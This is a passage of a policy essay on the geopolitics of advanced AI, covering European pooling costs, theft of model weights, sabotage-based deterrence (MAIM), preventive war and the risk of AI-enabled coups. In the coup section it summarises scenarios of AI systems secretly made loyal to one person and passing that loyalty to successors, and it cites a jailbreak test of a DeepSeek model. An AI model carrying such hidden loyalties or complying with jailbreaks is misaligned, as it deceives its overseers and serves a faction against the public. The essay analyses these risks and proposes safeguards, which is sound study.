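A serious attempt to compete at the frontier would probably cost about as much as one of the largest American technology companies spends. Goldman Sachs projected that those companies would make $764 billion of capital investments in 2026, or about $2.1 billion a day. A fifth of that total is $153 billion a year, excluding researchers' pay. European programmes are far smaller. Besides the gigafactories, they include a £1.1 billion British plan described in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* and the £2 billion for public computing in the UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap*.

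| Programme | Cost | Days of the American giants' 2026 capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| British AI sovereignty plan | £1.1bn (about $1.5bn) | 0.7 |
| British public computing to 2030 | £2bn (about $2.7bn) | 1.3 |
| Mistral's September 2026 funding | $3.4bn | 1.6 |
| EU gigafactories | €20bn (about $22.5bn) | 11 |
| Shared frontier project, each year | $153bn | 73 |

The coalition could afford the $153 billion, which is about 0.6% of the combined GDP of the EU, Canada and Australia, and much less than European countries have promised to spend on defence. But it is also about 70% of the EU's annual budget, so national governments would have to raise most of the money themselves and justify the spending to voters for years.

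Money might not be enough either. Leicht points out that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now rents computing power to its rival Anthropic, and that Meta's superintelligence lab has struggled with internal conflict. Both had far more chips and experience than a new European project would start with. A coalition of governments could tolerate losses that shareholders would not, but would find it harder to dismiss a failing manager or move a site out of a minister's constituency.

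### Airbus and CERN

Supporters of pooling often mention Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments backed from the late 1960s to compete with American companies. The example is encouraging in one respect, because the project continued after the British government withdrew in 1969. Britain did not become a full partner until 1979. But Airbus delivered its first aircraft in 1974 and did not overtake Boeing in deliveries until 2003. It had time to catch up because an airliner stays on sale for decades, and Boeing's lead did not help it design the next aircraft ten times faster. Airbus could also build wings in one country and fuselages in another, whereas a large training run is much harder to divide.

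CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is a better example of countries sharing one very expensive set of machines. But its annual budget is less than $2 billion, which is less than the American tech giants spend in a day. Its founding convention also rules out military work and requires it to make its results public. A "CERN for AI" with the same rules might be good for science, but it would publish its best model for everyone, including the two superpowers, so its members would not control the model.

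If the members kept the model secret, they would have to decide who commanded it. If seven governments each had a veto and each independently supported nine proposals in ten, all seven would agree less than half the time. With majority voting they would nearly always reach a decision, but any government could be overruled on how the system was used. A French president who could be outvoted on the use of a decisive weapon might prefer a weaker model under French command, as France has kept its own nuclear forces.

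### Building or buying

The argument for pooling is strongest for those who accept two premises Leicht sets out, that the best systems will give their owners a decisive advantage and that the United States is too unpredictable to rely on. If both are true, a country without its own frontier model is at the mercy of whoever has one. Leicht still thinks bargaining for access is the best option for now. The essay is meant both as a plan for governments that want one and as a way to show sceptics how much it would take.

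Most other writers recommend something less ambitious. Chatham House says the EU will not become a frontier leader, but thinks pooling could give it some autonomy and a stronger negotiating position. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) also argues that middle powers can preserve some choice by working together, although none can match the leaders alone. Liu's *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (2026) recommends small partnerships built on complementary strengths. These approaches could reduce the harm to Europe if it lost access to others' advanced AI, but none would give Europe control of the technology.

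Buying access is by far the cheapest course, and it gives a country better models than it could build. At their June 2026 summit, G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let chosen countries or companies use advanced American models despite the restrictions on foreigners, according to iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, argued that European use of the best models was in both sides' interest. But an American president can end such a scheme as quickly as he approved it, and a partner that had built no alternative would be left with only Chinese open-weight models and Mistral's.

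A sensible compromise would be to buy access to the best models and, as a backup, fund a European lab that stays within a year of the frontier and enough domestic computing power to run its models. Judging by Mistral's record, the backup might cost several billion dollars a year, a small fraction of the price of a frontier project. It would work well if AI improved steadily, because a country that lost access to the best models would be less than a year behind. If AI began to speed up its own development, a year's lag could be disastrous, and only a frontier project would protect Europe.

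A frontier project is also least likely to succeed if advanced AI arrives soon, because large data centres take years to build. Europe 2031 forecasts that most of the extra capacity from a decision in 2026 would not open until 2030 or 2031. If advanced AI arrives before then, Europe would have done better to spend the money on access. If it takes until the late 2030s, a coalition that started now would have time to build the data centres and train the staff, though it would still have to persuade its members to keep paying for a decade.

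## Russia and other states that could strike, steal or obstruct

Russia is less likely than France to build advanced AI, but it has many more ways to interfere with a country that is building it. Its hackers have broken into Microsoft, Western governments blame its agents for sabotage across Europe, and it has the world's largest nuclear arsenal. Israel and North Korea have some of the same abilities on a smaller scale.

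### What the three states have

Russia's main AI developers are Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, and the search company Yandex. In November 2025 Sberbank released a version of its GigaChat model with about 700 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Kimi K3. Some other Russian developers build on Chinese models. T-Bank, for example, based T-Pro 2.0 on Alibaba's Qwen. None of these models is close to the frontier. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* says Vladimir Putin is unlikely to get superintelligence first, but would probably threaten sabotage if the United States came close to it.

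Nobody has published a reliable count of Russia's AI chips. Yandex's three best-known supercomputers, from 2021, have about 3,800 older Nvidia chips, equivalent to roughly 1,200 H100s. Sanctions have made newer chips harder to buy, but trade records from 2024 reportedly show an Indian drug company shipping about 1,100 AI servers to Russia, enough to hold almost 9,000 top chips. Together, the supercomputers and servers would provide about 10,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.06% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Even ten times that amount would be less than 1%.

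| | AI developers | Known AI hardware | Hacking record | Nuclear warheads, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Sberbank, Yandex | Perhaps 10,000 H100-equivalents | Blackouts in Ukraine; theft of Microsoft emails and source code | About 4,300 |
| Israel | AI21 Labs and many start-ups | 2,048 H100s in Nvidia's Israel-1, plus other sites | Widely credited, with the United States, for the Stuxnet attack on Iran's centrifuges | About 90, which it has never acknowledged |
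| North Korea | None of note | Very little | $1.5 billion cryptocurrency theft in 2025 | About 50 |

Israel has the best engineers of the three relative to its size, and Nvidia employs thousands of people there. But the most ambitious AI company there, Safe Superintelligence, is American, with offices in Tel Aviv and California. Israel also depends on American weapons and chips, so it has little reason to attack the leading labs.

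North Korea has almost no AI industry, but it has placed thousands of its programmers in remote jobs at foreign companies under false names. They mostly earn money for the government. One who got a job at an AI lab or one of its suppliers would be very useful to a spy agency.

### Stealing a model

A thief would mainly want the model's weights. American labs don't publish the size of their best models, but Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would take about 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, which fits on a portable drive. To build a better successor, the thief would also need the training code, the data and the engineers' knowledge of what had failed. These are harder to steal because they are spread across many computers and people.

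A government could easily run a single copy. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 35 could hold a model the size of K3. But much of the power of advanced AI would come from running huge numbers of copies at once. With 10,000 H100s, Russia could run fewer than 300 copies, while the hardware OpenAI was renting at the end of 2025 could run almost 50,000.

A stolen copy would also go out of date. In the earlier example of accelerating progress, if a state stole the leader's model in month 18 and could not improve it, the leader would have a model eight times as capable shortly after month 23. If progress were steady, with a doubling every 12 months, the leader's model would be only about a third better by then. So theft would help a state with few chips much more in a slow race than in a fast one.

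China could do far more with a stolen model than Russia could, because it has far more computing power. But Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China's shortage of chips might keep it from competing even if it had the same models as the United States. Russia might do best to trade a stolen model to China for access to Chinese data centres, though that would make Russia dependent on China. A few hundred copies of a model with first-rate hacking skills would still be valuable to Russian or North Korean intelligence.

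Public information about the labs' security is worrying. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call security at most labs remarkably lax. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, think China could very likely steal a model if it wanted to, though they add that AI could change this by improving either attack or defence. When Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, it said the new standard was not meant to stop state hacking programmes that specifically targeted the company. Insiders are also a danger. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files, many of them about AI chips, while secretly working with Chinese companies.

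### Deterrence by sabotage

A state that can't steal a decisive system might try to stop anyone from building one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that the threat of sabotage could deter all the great powers from building such a system. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

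One argument for deterrence begins with a government that sees a rival approaching superintelligence. The rival may be able to dominate everyone else if it keeps control of the superintelligence, and everyone is in danger if it doesn't, so the government has a reason to stop the project either way. It also has the means, because frontier AI needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide or put underground. It could start with espionage, then secretly corrupt training runs, then openly attack data centres and power plants with cyberweapons, and finally use missiles. A rival that expected this would see little point in racing.

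Hendrycks and his co-authors think this is already roughly how states would behave, and they want to make it more stable. They propose that states explain in advance which projects they would sabotage and how they would escalate. The clearest trigger would be an "intelligence recursion", meaning AI systems doing AI research without human involvement. States would also build data centres far from cities, avoid hardening them so much that only missiles could stop them, and eventually accept inspections.

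Delaney breaks the argument into three claims about the United States and China, and gives a probability for each:

- There is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence.
- If so, there is a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months.
- If both of those happen, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

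Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that deterrence by sabotage will accurately describe events. Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, since it cannot compete in AI any other way.

Russia would gain little from delaying only the United States, because that could put China in the lead. To keep anyone from getting superintelligence, Russia would have to sabotage Chinese labs too, and it has relied heavily on Chinese trade and electronics since invading Ukraine. It might prefer Chinese dominance to American dominance, but it would then depend on how China treated a weaker neighbour with a long shared border.

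### Objections and replies

Critics' first objection is that states wouldn't know when to strike. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and Wildeford and Delaney expect a state to have trouble choosing which of many small steps to treat as intolerable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that recursive self-improvement would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to react. They also argue that a threat can work without a precise red line. For example, nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would provoke American nuclear retaliation, yet no state has taken down the American power grid.

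That example only partly answers the objection, because a national blackout is a single dramatic event, whereas a lab could hand over its research to AI one task at a time. Another critic, David Abecassis, argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks, in which case the red line would come too late. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that inspections could then help states enforce earlier red lines.

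A rival's progress may also be hard to see. Spies can find a large data centre, but it is much harder to tell what the models inside can do. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race to superintelligence would have this problem, and that the threat of sabotage gives states a reason to accept inspections. They are probably right about the first point, but Russia would have less to offer than China in return for inspection rights, because it has no frontier project of its own for others to inspect.

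Attackers might also hide who they are. This matters for avoiding war, because if Russia secretly damaged an American data centre, Washington might blame China. Hendrycks and Khoja, however, say anonymity doesn't matter, because sabotage stops a project whether or not anyone identifies the saboteur.

Critics also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. RAND's Iskander Rehman and two colleagues point out that a state that stops its programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still slow the state down by forcing it to spend money on protection, and would encourage it to choose less alarming methods. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also predicts that deterrence will slow AI progress but not stop it permanently.

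The most serious objection to MAIM is that sabotage could start a war. In 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Mazarr, one of Rehman's co-authors, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr adds that the Cold War analogy is backwards, because nuclear peace depended on neither side being able to gain by striking first, while MAIM depends on both being ready to do so.

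Hendrycks and Khoja think gradual escalation would give governments time to negotiate, and that an unregulated race would be more dangerous. But their approach requires AI projects to stay vulnerable. Mazarr would rather protect data centres, spread them out, and have both superpowers promise not to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes deterring conflict by making AI industries more resilient. But protection that stops hackers but not missiles could make matters worse. *Against racing to AGI* warns that deterrence would be dangerously unstable if missiles were the only threat left.

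### When a losing state might attack

A preventive attack is an attempt to stop a rival before it becomes too strong to resist. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes a RAND study that lists four things leaders would consider: how the balance of power is likely to shift, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose, and whether conflict with the rival is inevitable. The study finds the risk highest when leaders expect AI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if those advantages would arrive quickly and persist.

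A simple calculation shows how much depends on these beliefs. Suppose a leader thinks that being dominated by the rival would be as bad as a ruinous war. Let *d* be the chance that the rival will dominate if left alone, *s* the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *w* the chance that the attack would start a ruinous war. The leader should attack only if:

*w < ds / (1 − d + ds)*

| Chance of domination without an attack | Chance that an attack would prevent it | Highest risk of war worth accepting |
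|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 4% |
| 30% | 40% | 15% |
| 90% | 40% | 78% |

A leader who is almost certain of being dominated might rationally accept a grave risk of war, but one with more doubts should not, particularly if attacking would only delay the rival. Missile strikes on another nuclear power would probably carry a risk of war well above 15%, but a covert cyberattack might not.

Analysts have several reasons to doubt that a leader would reach the last row. AI may spread slowly enough for other states to adapt, and leaders may not take superintelligence seriously. An attacker could not be sure of destroying every copy of a model. Karl Mueller suggests in the Perry World House collection that China might prefer to copy American advances. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider preventive war unlikely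 in absolute terms. They also think a state that already had advanced AI would be more likely to attack to protect its monopoly than another state would be to attack to prevent one.

History also suggests that states are reluctant to attack a strong enemy in this way. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and attacked Iran's nuclear programme in June 2025, but none of those countries could respond with nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s and decided against it. Attacks can also backfire. After the 1981 strike, Iraq put much more effort into a secret weapons programme.

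Russia is the most likely exception. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a nuclear power with a weak AI industry might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. If they are right, very good security at American labs could make war more likely by taking away Russia's less violent options.

Leaders' beliefs about AI could change quickly. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises about a sudden AI breakthrough. Participants who thought the state that got there first would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the US government's usual procedures. Clark points out that explaining the power of advanced AI to political leaders could help them prepare for it, but could also make them more willing to attack.

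### Why nuclear threats are a poor tool for bargaining

Russia's nuclear arsenal protects it well against invasion, and advanced AI might not change that. James Fearon argues in the Perry World House collection that a state planning to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons would need thousands of steps to go right in an operation it could never test. The enemy could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks, or find other ways to deliver its bombs. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defences.

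But weapons that can prevent an invasion are much less useful for making another country stop what it is doing. Fearon compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more has an advantage. A government fighting for its survival can accept a very high risk. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but has not been able to make it give up its nuclear programme.

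AI development makes this problem worse because it happens gradually. Suppose a rival will take ten steps toward superintelligence, each adding three percentage points to its chance of dominating Russia. Even if Russia considered domination as bad as nuclear war, it should not run more than a 3% risk of nuclear war to prevent any single step. All ten together might justify a much larger risk, but Russia would never face them all at once. Russia faced a similar problem with its nuclear warnings over Ukraine. They probably slowed Western arms deliveries, but the West still sent tanks, then longer-range missiles, then fighter jets.

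Russia could severely damage AI development if it were desperate enough. Delaney estimates that a few nuclear explosions high above the United States could set AI back by years, because the electromagnetic pulse would damage the power grid and electronics across much of the country. But this would be a nuclear attack, and Russia would have to expect a nuclear response.

If Fearon is right, Russia doesn't need to take such a risk, because its weapons will keep protecting it from conquest whoever leads in AI, though not from falling far behind economically. If he is wrong, and Russian leaders come to believe that American AI could soon disarm them, they would have to act while their weapons still worked. Even then, Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and he worries more about a crisis between two frightened governments.

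Britain's roughly 225 nuclear warheads and France's 290 would not help either country control advanced AI. Neither could credibly threaten to bomb an ally's data centres, and Britain's missiles come from a stock it shares with the United States. But each country normally keeps at least one nuclear-armed submarine at sea, which makes invasion or nuclear blackmail very risky for any attacker. Both can therefore rely somewhat more safely on buying access to American models, especially France, which builds its own missiles.

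### Whether the power to block counts

A state's power to block others from controlling advanced AI should be ranked separately from its own chance of controlling it. In the calculation from the first section, Russia's chance of control comes almost entirely from *t*, the chance of taking a decisive system by theft or force. That chance is small because Russia would have to steal the system at the right moment and then keep it ahead of rival systems with very few chips. Sabotaging other states' projects would barely raise Russia's own chance of control.

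Blocking could raise a state's rank if it led to a share of control. Russia might, for instance, offer to leave American data centres alone in return for a seat on a joint project. But Russia, like America's allies, could not hold the United States to the agreement. Washington would also be reluctant to give an adversary a say over its most powerful system.

The United States and China would still rank first in power to block advanced AI, because they have the strongest combination of cyber forces, conventional weapons and control over supplies. Russia and Taiwan would be nearly tied for third. Taiwan could cut off most new AI chips within months, and Russia could attack the machines already running. Israel would rank somewhat lower because, although it has excellent hackers, it depends on the United States, which it would have to attack. North Korea could steal from a lab or disrupt one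 for a while, but probably could not hold back a superpower's whole AI industry without using nuclear weapons.

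## Whose control observers fear most

North Korea's government is among the last that most people would want to control advanced AI, but it has very little chance of doing so. The United States has the best chance, and its government is far less brutal. Which of them deserves more worry depends on what each would do with the technology as well as on how likely each is to control it.

### Likelihood and brutality

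One way to combine the two is to calculate the expected harm from each state:

*Expected harm = chance of control × chance of abuse if in control × damage from the abuse*

The numbers below are invented, with damage on a scale where 100 is a catastrophe for the whole world.

| Invented example | Chance of control | Chance of abuse if in control | Damage | Harm if in control | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
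| Brutal state | 0.1% | 90% | 100 | 90 | 0.09 |
| Milder state | 40% | 10% | 50 | 5 | 2.0 |

The brutal state would be 18 times as dangerous as the milder state if it had control. But the milder state is 400 times as likely to get control, so its expected harm is 22 times as large. The brutal state would become the greater worry if its chance of control rose above about 2.2%, or if it could do more than 22 times as much damage as the table assumes. Some writers on cruel and fanatical rulers think advanced AI could make that much damage possible.

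### Cruel and fanatical leaders

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) examines leaders with strong signs of narcissism, psychopathy, sadism or Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others for gain). Its examples are mostly past dictators, such as Hitler, Stalin, Mao and Saddam Hussein. Althaus and Baumann suspect that such people reach high office unusually often, because they crave power and will deceive others to get it. Such a leader might ignore warnings that an AI system was unsafe, and would be quicker to make threats. If the technology also let the leader live indefinitely, the cruelty might never end.

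Althaus and Baumann call the evidence for some of these links fairly weak. Historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders whose rule ended in disaster, and political instability or extreme ideology might explain much of the harm. Althaus and Baumann also warn that the most dangerous people are good at hiding what they are like. This makes it hard to rank countries by their leaders' character, and a single succession can change the ranking. Autocracy makes more depend on the leader's character, but some autocrats, such as Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew, governed relatively well.

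Althaus returned to the subject with co-authors in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*. They define fanatics as people who are absolutely certain, divide humanity into good and evil, and are willing to use any means. By their count, fanaticism was a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. Totalitarian regimes account for 60% of the deaths from mass violence in that period, other authoritarian regimes for 30%, and democracies for less than 3%. Althaus and co-authors acknowledge that these figures depend on many debatable classifications. The figures also depend on how many people lived under each kind of regime.

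The essay names only Iran, North Korea and Afghanistan as authoritarian states clearly ruled by fanatical ideologies. Together they have about 0.5% of world GDP. The essay calls it next to impossible for the most fanatical regimes to catch up in AI, although autocracies with skilled hackers might steal it. It describes China's government as authoritarian but pragmatic, and far from Mao's fanaticism. It is more critical of Russia's propaganda, which mixes religion with nationalist myth. It also describes worrying tendencies in democracies, including Hindu nationalism in India and deepening polarisation in the United States.

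Fanatics might do vastly more damage than other rulers because some of them want their enemies to suffer. The essay reports a survey that asked 1,084 people whether humans should create hell, if it did not exist, to punish evil people forever. Between 11% and 14% of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan consistently supported eternal punishment, as did 19% to 25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. Online surveys are unreliable on questions this strange, and citizens' answers are weak evidence of what their rulers want. Still, if a fanatical government could act on such wishes with advanced AI, the damage could easily pass the threshold in the example above. The comparison would then depend on whether that government's chance of control was one in a thousand or one in a million, which nobody can estimate well.

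### Coups with AI

A country with a decent government today could have a much worse one by the time it controls advanced AI. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize power in an established democracy. Coups have always required many soldiers to follow orders and many civil servants to keep the government running. Their refusal can stop a would-be dictator, but advanced AI could replace them.

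Forethought describes several ways this could happen. A president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and officials might deploy them in a crisis without deciding what they should do if an order is illegal. The head of an AI company might secretly make its systems loyal to one person, then have those systems pass the loyalty to their successors, including ones the army later buys. Or a few people might keep the best systems for themselves and use them to hack the army or plan a more traditional coup. The plotters wouldn't need to control the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest stayed out.

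All this requires AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and hacking. The danger is greatest in the country that leads in AI, which Forethought says is currently the United States and might later be China. If its lead were overwhelming, whoever seized power there might effectively control the rest of the world. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* also describes the risk of such coups as particularly acute in the United States, because a few companies there have the most advanced AI.

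Government control of the labs could make this worse, because Forethought expects a single national project to be easier to misuse than several competing ones. In the first section's invented example, a government takeover of State A's labs raised the state's chance of controlling advanced AI from 19% to 37%. If the takeover also doubled the chance of abuse from 10% to 20%, the expected harm from State A's control would almost quadruple.

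Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists a takeover of a democracy by a few people separately from a worldwide shift toward authoritarianism. A long American lead might help prevent that shift, but it would make a takeover in Washington far more dangerous for everyone else.

### The case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for an American lead largely because of what a dictator could do with superintelligence. In *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he imagines robotic police that never disobey and AI systems that examine every citizen for signs of dissent. Past dictators had to fear coups and uprisings, but a ruler with these tools might stay in power permanently. Aschenbrenner does not claim to know which values are right, and he prefers democracy partly for that reason, because it can correct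 its mistakes. He is also unsure of the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, but cites its detention of Uyghurs and its suppression of Hong Kong.

Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) made a similar case for keeping democracies 12 to 24 months ahead. It singles out the Chinese Communist Party because the Party runs the world's largest authoritarian state and because China is the only country besides the United States with well-resourced labs pursuing the frontier. Like the expected-harm calculation, Anthropic's reasoning depends on both what a government might do and whether it could get the technology.

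Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic expects a long lead to help with safety. It says only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. It also cites an American government test in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests that used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models.

Anthropic would benefit commercially from restrictions on Chinese competitors, and its paper did not convince everyone. *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, in Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter, compares the company's confidence to religious dogma and accuses it of ignoring contrary evidence. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, in the Cairo Review, criticises the wider American belief that whoever reaches AGI wins.

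The paper also barely discusses whether democracy would survive. It names political stability during the economic transition as one of four fronts in the competition with China but does not pursue the subject. An argument for democratic control depends heavily on democracies staying democratic. Anthropic says that elected governments should be responsible for shaping AI, yet three months earlier it had refused to let an elected government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Those positions are compatible, but the refusal suggests that Anthropic did not consider elections a sufficient safeguard.

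Aschenbrenner's argument has the same weakness. Robots that never disobey would be as useful to an American president who ignored the Constitution as to a Chinese leader. Aschenbrenner accepts that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist crushing opponents, but he hopes the American founders' system would hold. The alliance of democracies he also hopes for might provide another check. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach found that most of Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts were holding up as of May 2026, but that no coordinated coalition had formed.

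Some people outside the United States also prefer an American lead. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?*, written by a non-American, says life under a dominant Communist Party might be fairly comfortable. A party with nothing to fear from protest might tolerate more of it, and superintelligence could help a planned economy avoid disasters. But the essay predicts that a liberal society would make more moral progress and that an American lab would do more safety work. It cites Taiwan, which shares China's cultural heritage but is far more liberal, as a sign that the problem is the Party and not Chinese culture. One commenter objected that the Party's worldview has changed several times in the past century and could change again. That is a good reason not to assume the worst, but permanent rule by one leader could end such changes.

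### The case against trusting American control

*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, by an author who is neither American nor Chinese, asks what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system. The question is fair because elections and courts mainly protect a country's own people. The United States has also fought many more wars abroad than China in recent decades, including this year's war against Iran. Perhaps China has fought less because it was weaker, in which case advanced AI could make it more aggressive.

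*China won't win the AI race* argues that a Chinese victory is unlikely but would not be much worse than an American one. Its author suggests that a party determined to keep power has a strong reason to stop any AI that might escape human control. The author adds that Beijing seems willing to put other goals ahead of speed, since it has refused some Nvidia chips and publicised court rulings that protect workers from being replaced by AI. But the author acknowledges that officials in authoritarian systems often hide bad news, as they did at Chernobyl. A worried Chinese engineer would have to tell superiors and hope they listened, while an American one could go to the press.

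The same post argues that America's military use of AI and its treatment of Anthropic weaken its claim to be the responsible power. The author, a citizen of an American ally, would still probably prefer an American victory. A commenter replied that the next administration would probably be better than Trump's. That would be an advantage of American control only if the technology doesn't let a president avoid being replaced.

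Democracies have also supported mass violence abroad. In the comments on *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an Indonesian sociologist pointed to the killing of 500,000 to a million people in Indonesia in 1965–66, which the United States encouraged. Althaus agreed that America bore substantial responsibility, but argued that its officials had to hide their actions from Congress and the public because those actions violated American principles. The US government later declassified the documents, and people could openly condemn the killings. This openness distinguishes the United States from a dictatorship, but it came too late to help the victims. An official who used advanced AI to keep power might never have to release such documents.

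### How likely the institutions are to survive

People who trust American control and people who fear it may disagree less than they seem to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States has a 40% chance of controlling advanced AI and China has a 15% chance. Under American control, the chance of abuse is 2% if American institutions survive and 60% if they fail. Under Chinese control, it is 40%. Abuse would do the same damage in every case.

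| Chance that American institutions survive | Chance of abuse if America has control | Overall chance of American control and abuse | Overall chance of Chinese control and abuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 3% | 6% |
| 60% | 25% | 10% | 6% |
| 30% | 43% | 17% | 6% |

In the middle row, American control is safer than Chinese control but adds more to the total risk because it is more likely. Both statements hold if American institutions have between about a 34% and a 78% chance of surviving. Someone whose estimate falls in that range can agree with Aschenbrenner about which country should lead and with Forethought about where a coup would matter most.

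The events of 2026 give some evidence about whether checks on a president would survive. Judge Lin ruled against the Pentagon, and other agencies could still buy Claude. But judges depend on officials to obey their rulings, and neither side in that case had an AI workforce that could replace those officials. Past success in restraining presidents is encouraging, but it may be weak evidence about a president who needs far less human help.

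### How an American lead looks from Beijing

Chinese leaders have long accused Washington of trying to hold their country back. In 2023 Xi said that Western countries led by the United States were pursuing "containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. In 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Such statements also serve Beijing's campaign against chip controls, so they may exaggerate its fears. But some analysts seem alarmed. After Anthropic gave selected partners its Mythos Preview model in April 2026, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a Gatling gun.

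A Chinese analyst could fear American dominance without thinking American leaders are unusually cruel, because a decisive lead might let the United States disarm China. Anthropic hopes a large lead would give the United States leverage over China on trade and strategic competition. Even if American institutions worked perfectly, China would have no say in how the United States used that power.

*Against Aschenbrenner* argues, as other critics do, that talk of an AI race helps create the danger it describes. It recommends treating such dangers as threats to all of humanity instead. This would be easier if both governments feared losing control of AI more than they feared each other.

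### One centre of power or several

If no government is entirely safe, it might be better for several to have advanced AI. Forethought suggests that this would let countries try different political systems and learn from each other. It also expects that governments would appeal to shared moral principles more often if they had to bargain than if one could simply give orders. America's allies would have a reason to support democracy in the United States, since they would expect a democratic America to be a better ally. But spreading advanced AI among several governments would also add to the risk of war and racing, and make it harder to stop someone from using a weapon that is hard to defend against, such as an engineered virus.

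Suppose every government with advanced AI has a 10% chance of becoming a permanent tyranny. If one government rules the world, there is a 10% chance that everyone lives under tyranny. If five governments each rule a fifth of the world and their chances are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one becomes a tyranny but only a one in 100,000 chance that all five do. On average, a tenth of the world lives under tyranny in both cases. If rivalry among the five adds a 5% chance of a war that ruins them all, the average share of the world lost to tyranny or war rises to 14.5%.

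The case for several centres of power depends on the free ones being able to restrain or eventually help the others, or on a worldwide tyranny being more than five times as bad as tyranny over a fifth of the world. The case would be stronger if competition also made each government behave better, and weaker if tyranny spread from one to the next.

Several centres of power could also let the most brutal regimes last. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that internal protest has not overthrown any of the most totalitarian fanatical regimes. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and foreign invasions removed the Nazis and the Khmer Rouge. AI surveillance would make protest even harder, and nuclear weapons already discourage invasion. So even if North Korea never controls the world's most powerful AI, it might use a weaker system to control its 26 million people indefinitely.

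### Where effort can change the outcome

A large danger may not deserve the most attention if people can do little about it. *Risks from malevolent actors*, a profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says that work on this problem could be among the best ways to improve the long-term future, but that the organisation knows of fewer promising opportunities there than in its top priorities. *Choosing a research topic is a whole research project in itself* quotes Jim Buhler's view that preventing malevolent control of AI may require different work from usual AI governance, so general progress might not solve the problem.

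Where people can best direct their effort also depends on who they are. American voters, judges and AI engineers can do more about abuse by the US government than about abuse by the Chinese government. A Dutch official who licenses chipmaking machines has little influence over either government's behaviour but can affect China's chance of getting advanced AI. For many people in democracies, this strengthens the case for paying attention to the United States.

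Someone who considers the United States the greatest danger could do more good by strengthening its safeguards than by weakening its lead over China. In the middle row of the table above, moving 10 percentage points of the chance of control from the United States to China would raise the overall chance of abuse by 1.5 points. Reducing the chance of abuse under American control from 25% to 20% would lower the overall chance by 2 points.

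Forethought recommends several such safeguards. Developers would train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and would let outsiders check them for secret loyalties. The army would buy AI from several suppliers, and no single person would command enough military AI to seize power. A powerful leader might later remove some of these rules. But leaders who do not yet know who will end up with the most power have a good reason to accept the rules now, since they would also protect those leaders from rivals.

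## Which governments and publics worry most

Governments and citizens also worry about who will control advanced AI, but the most worried are not always those with the least of it. They fear exclusion (losing access to the best models), domination (having to obey whichever state or company holds them), and loss of control (AI systems escaping everyone's command). A country's rank in AI should affect how much it fears exclusion and domination, but loss of control could hurt every country.

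### What realism predicts

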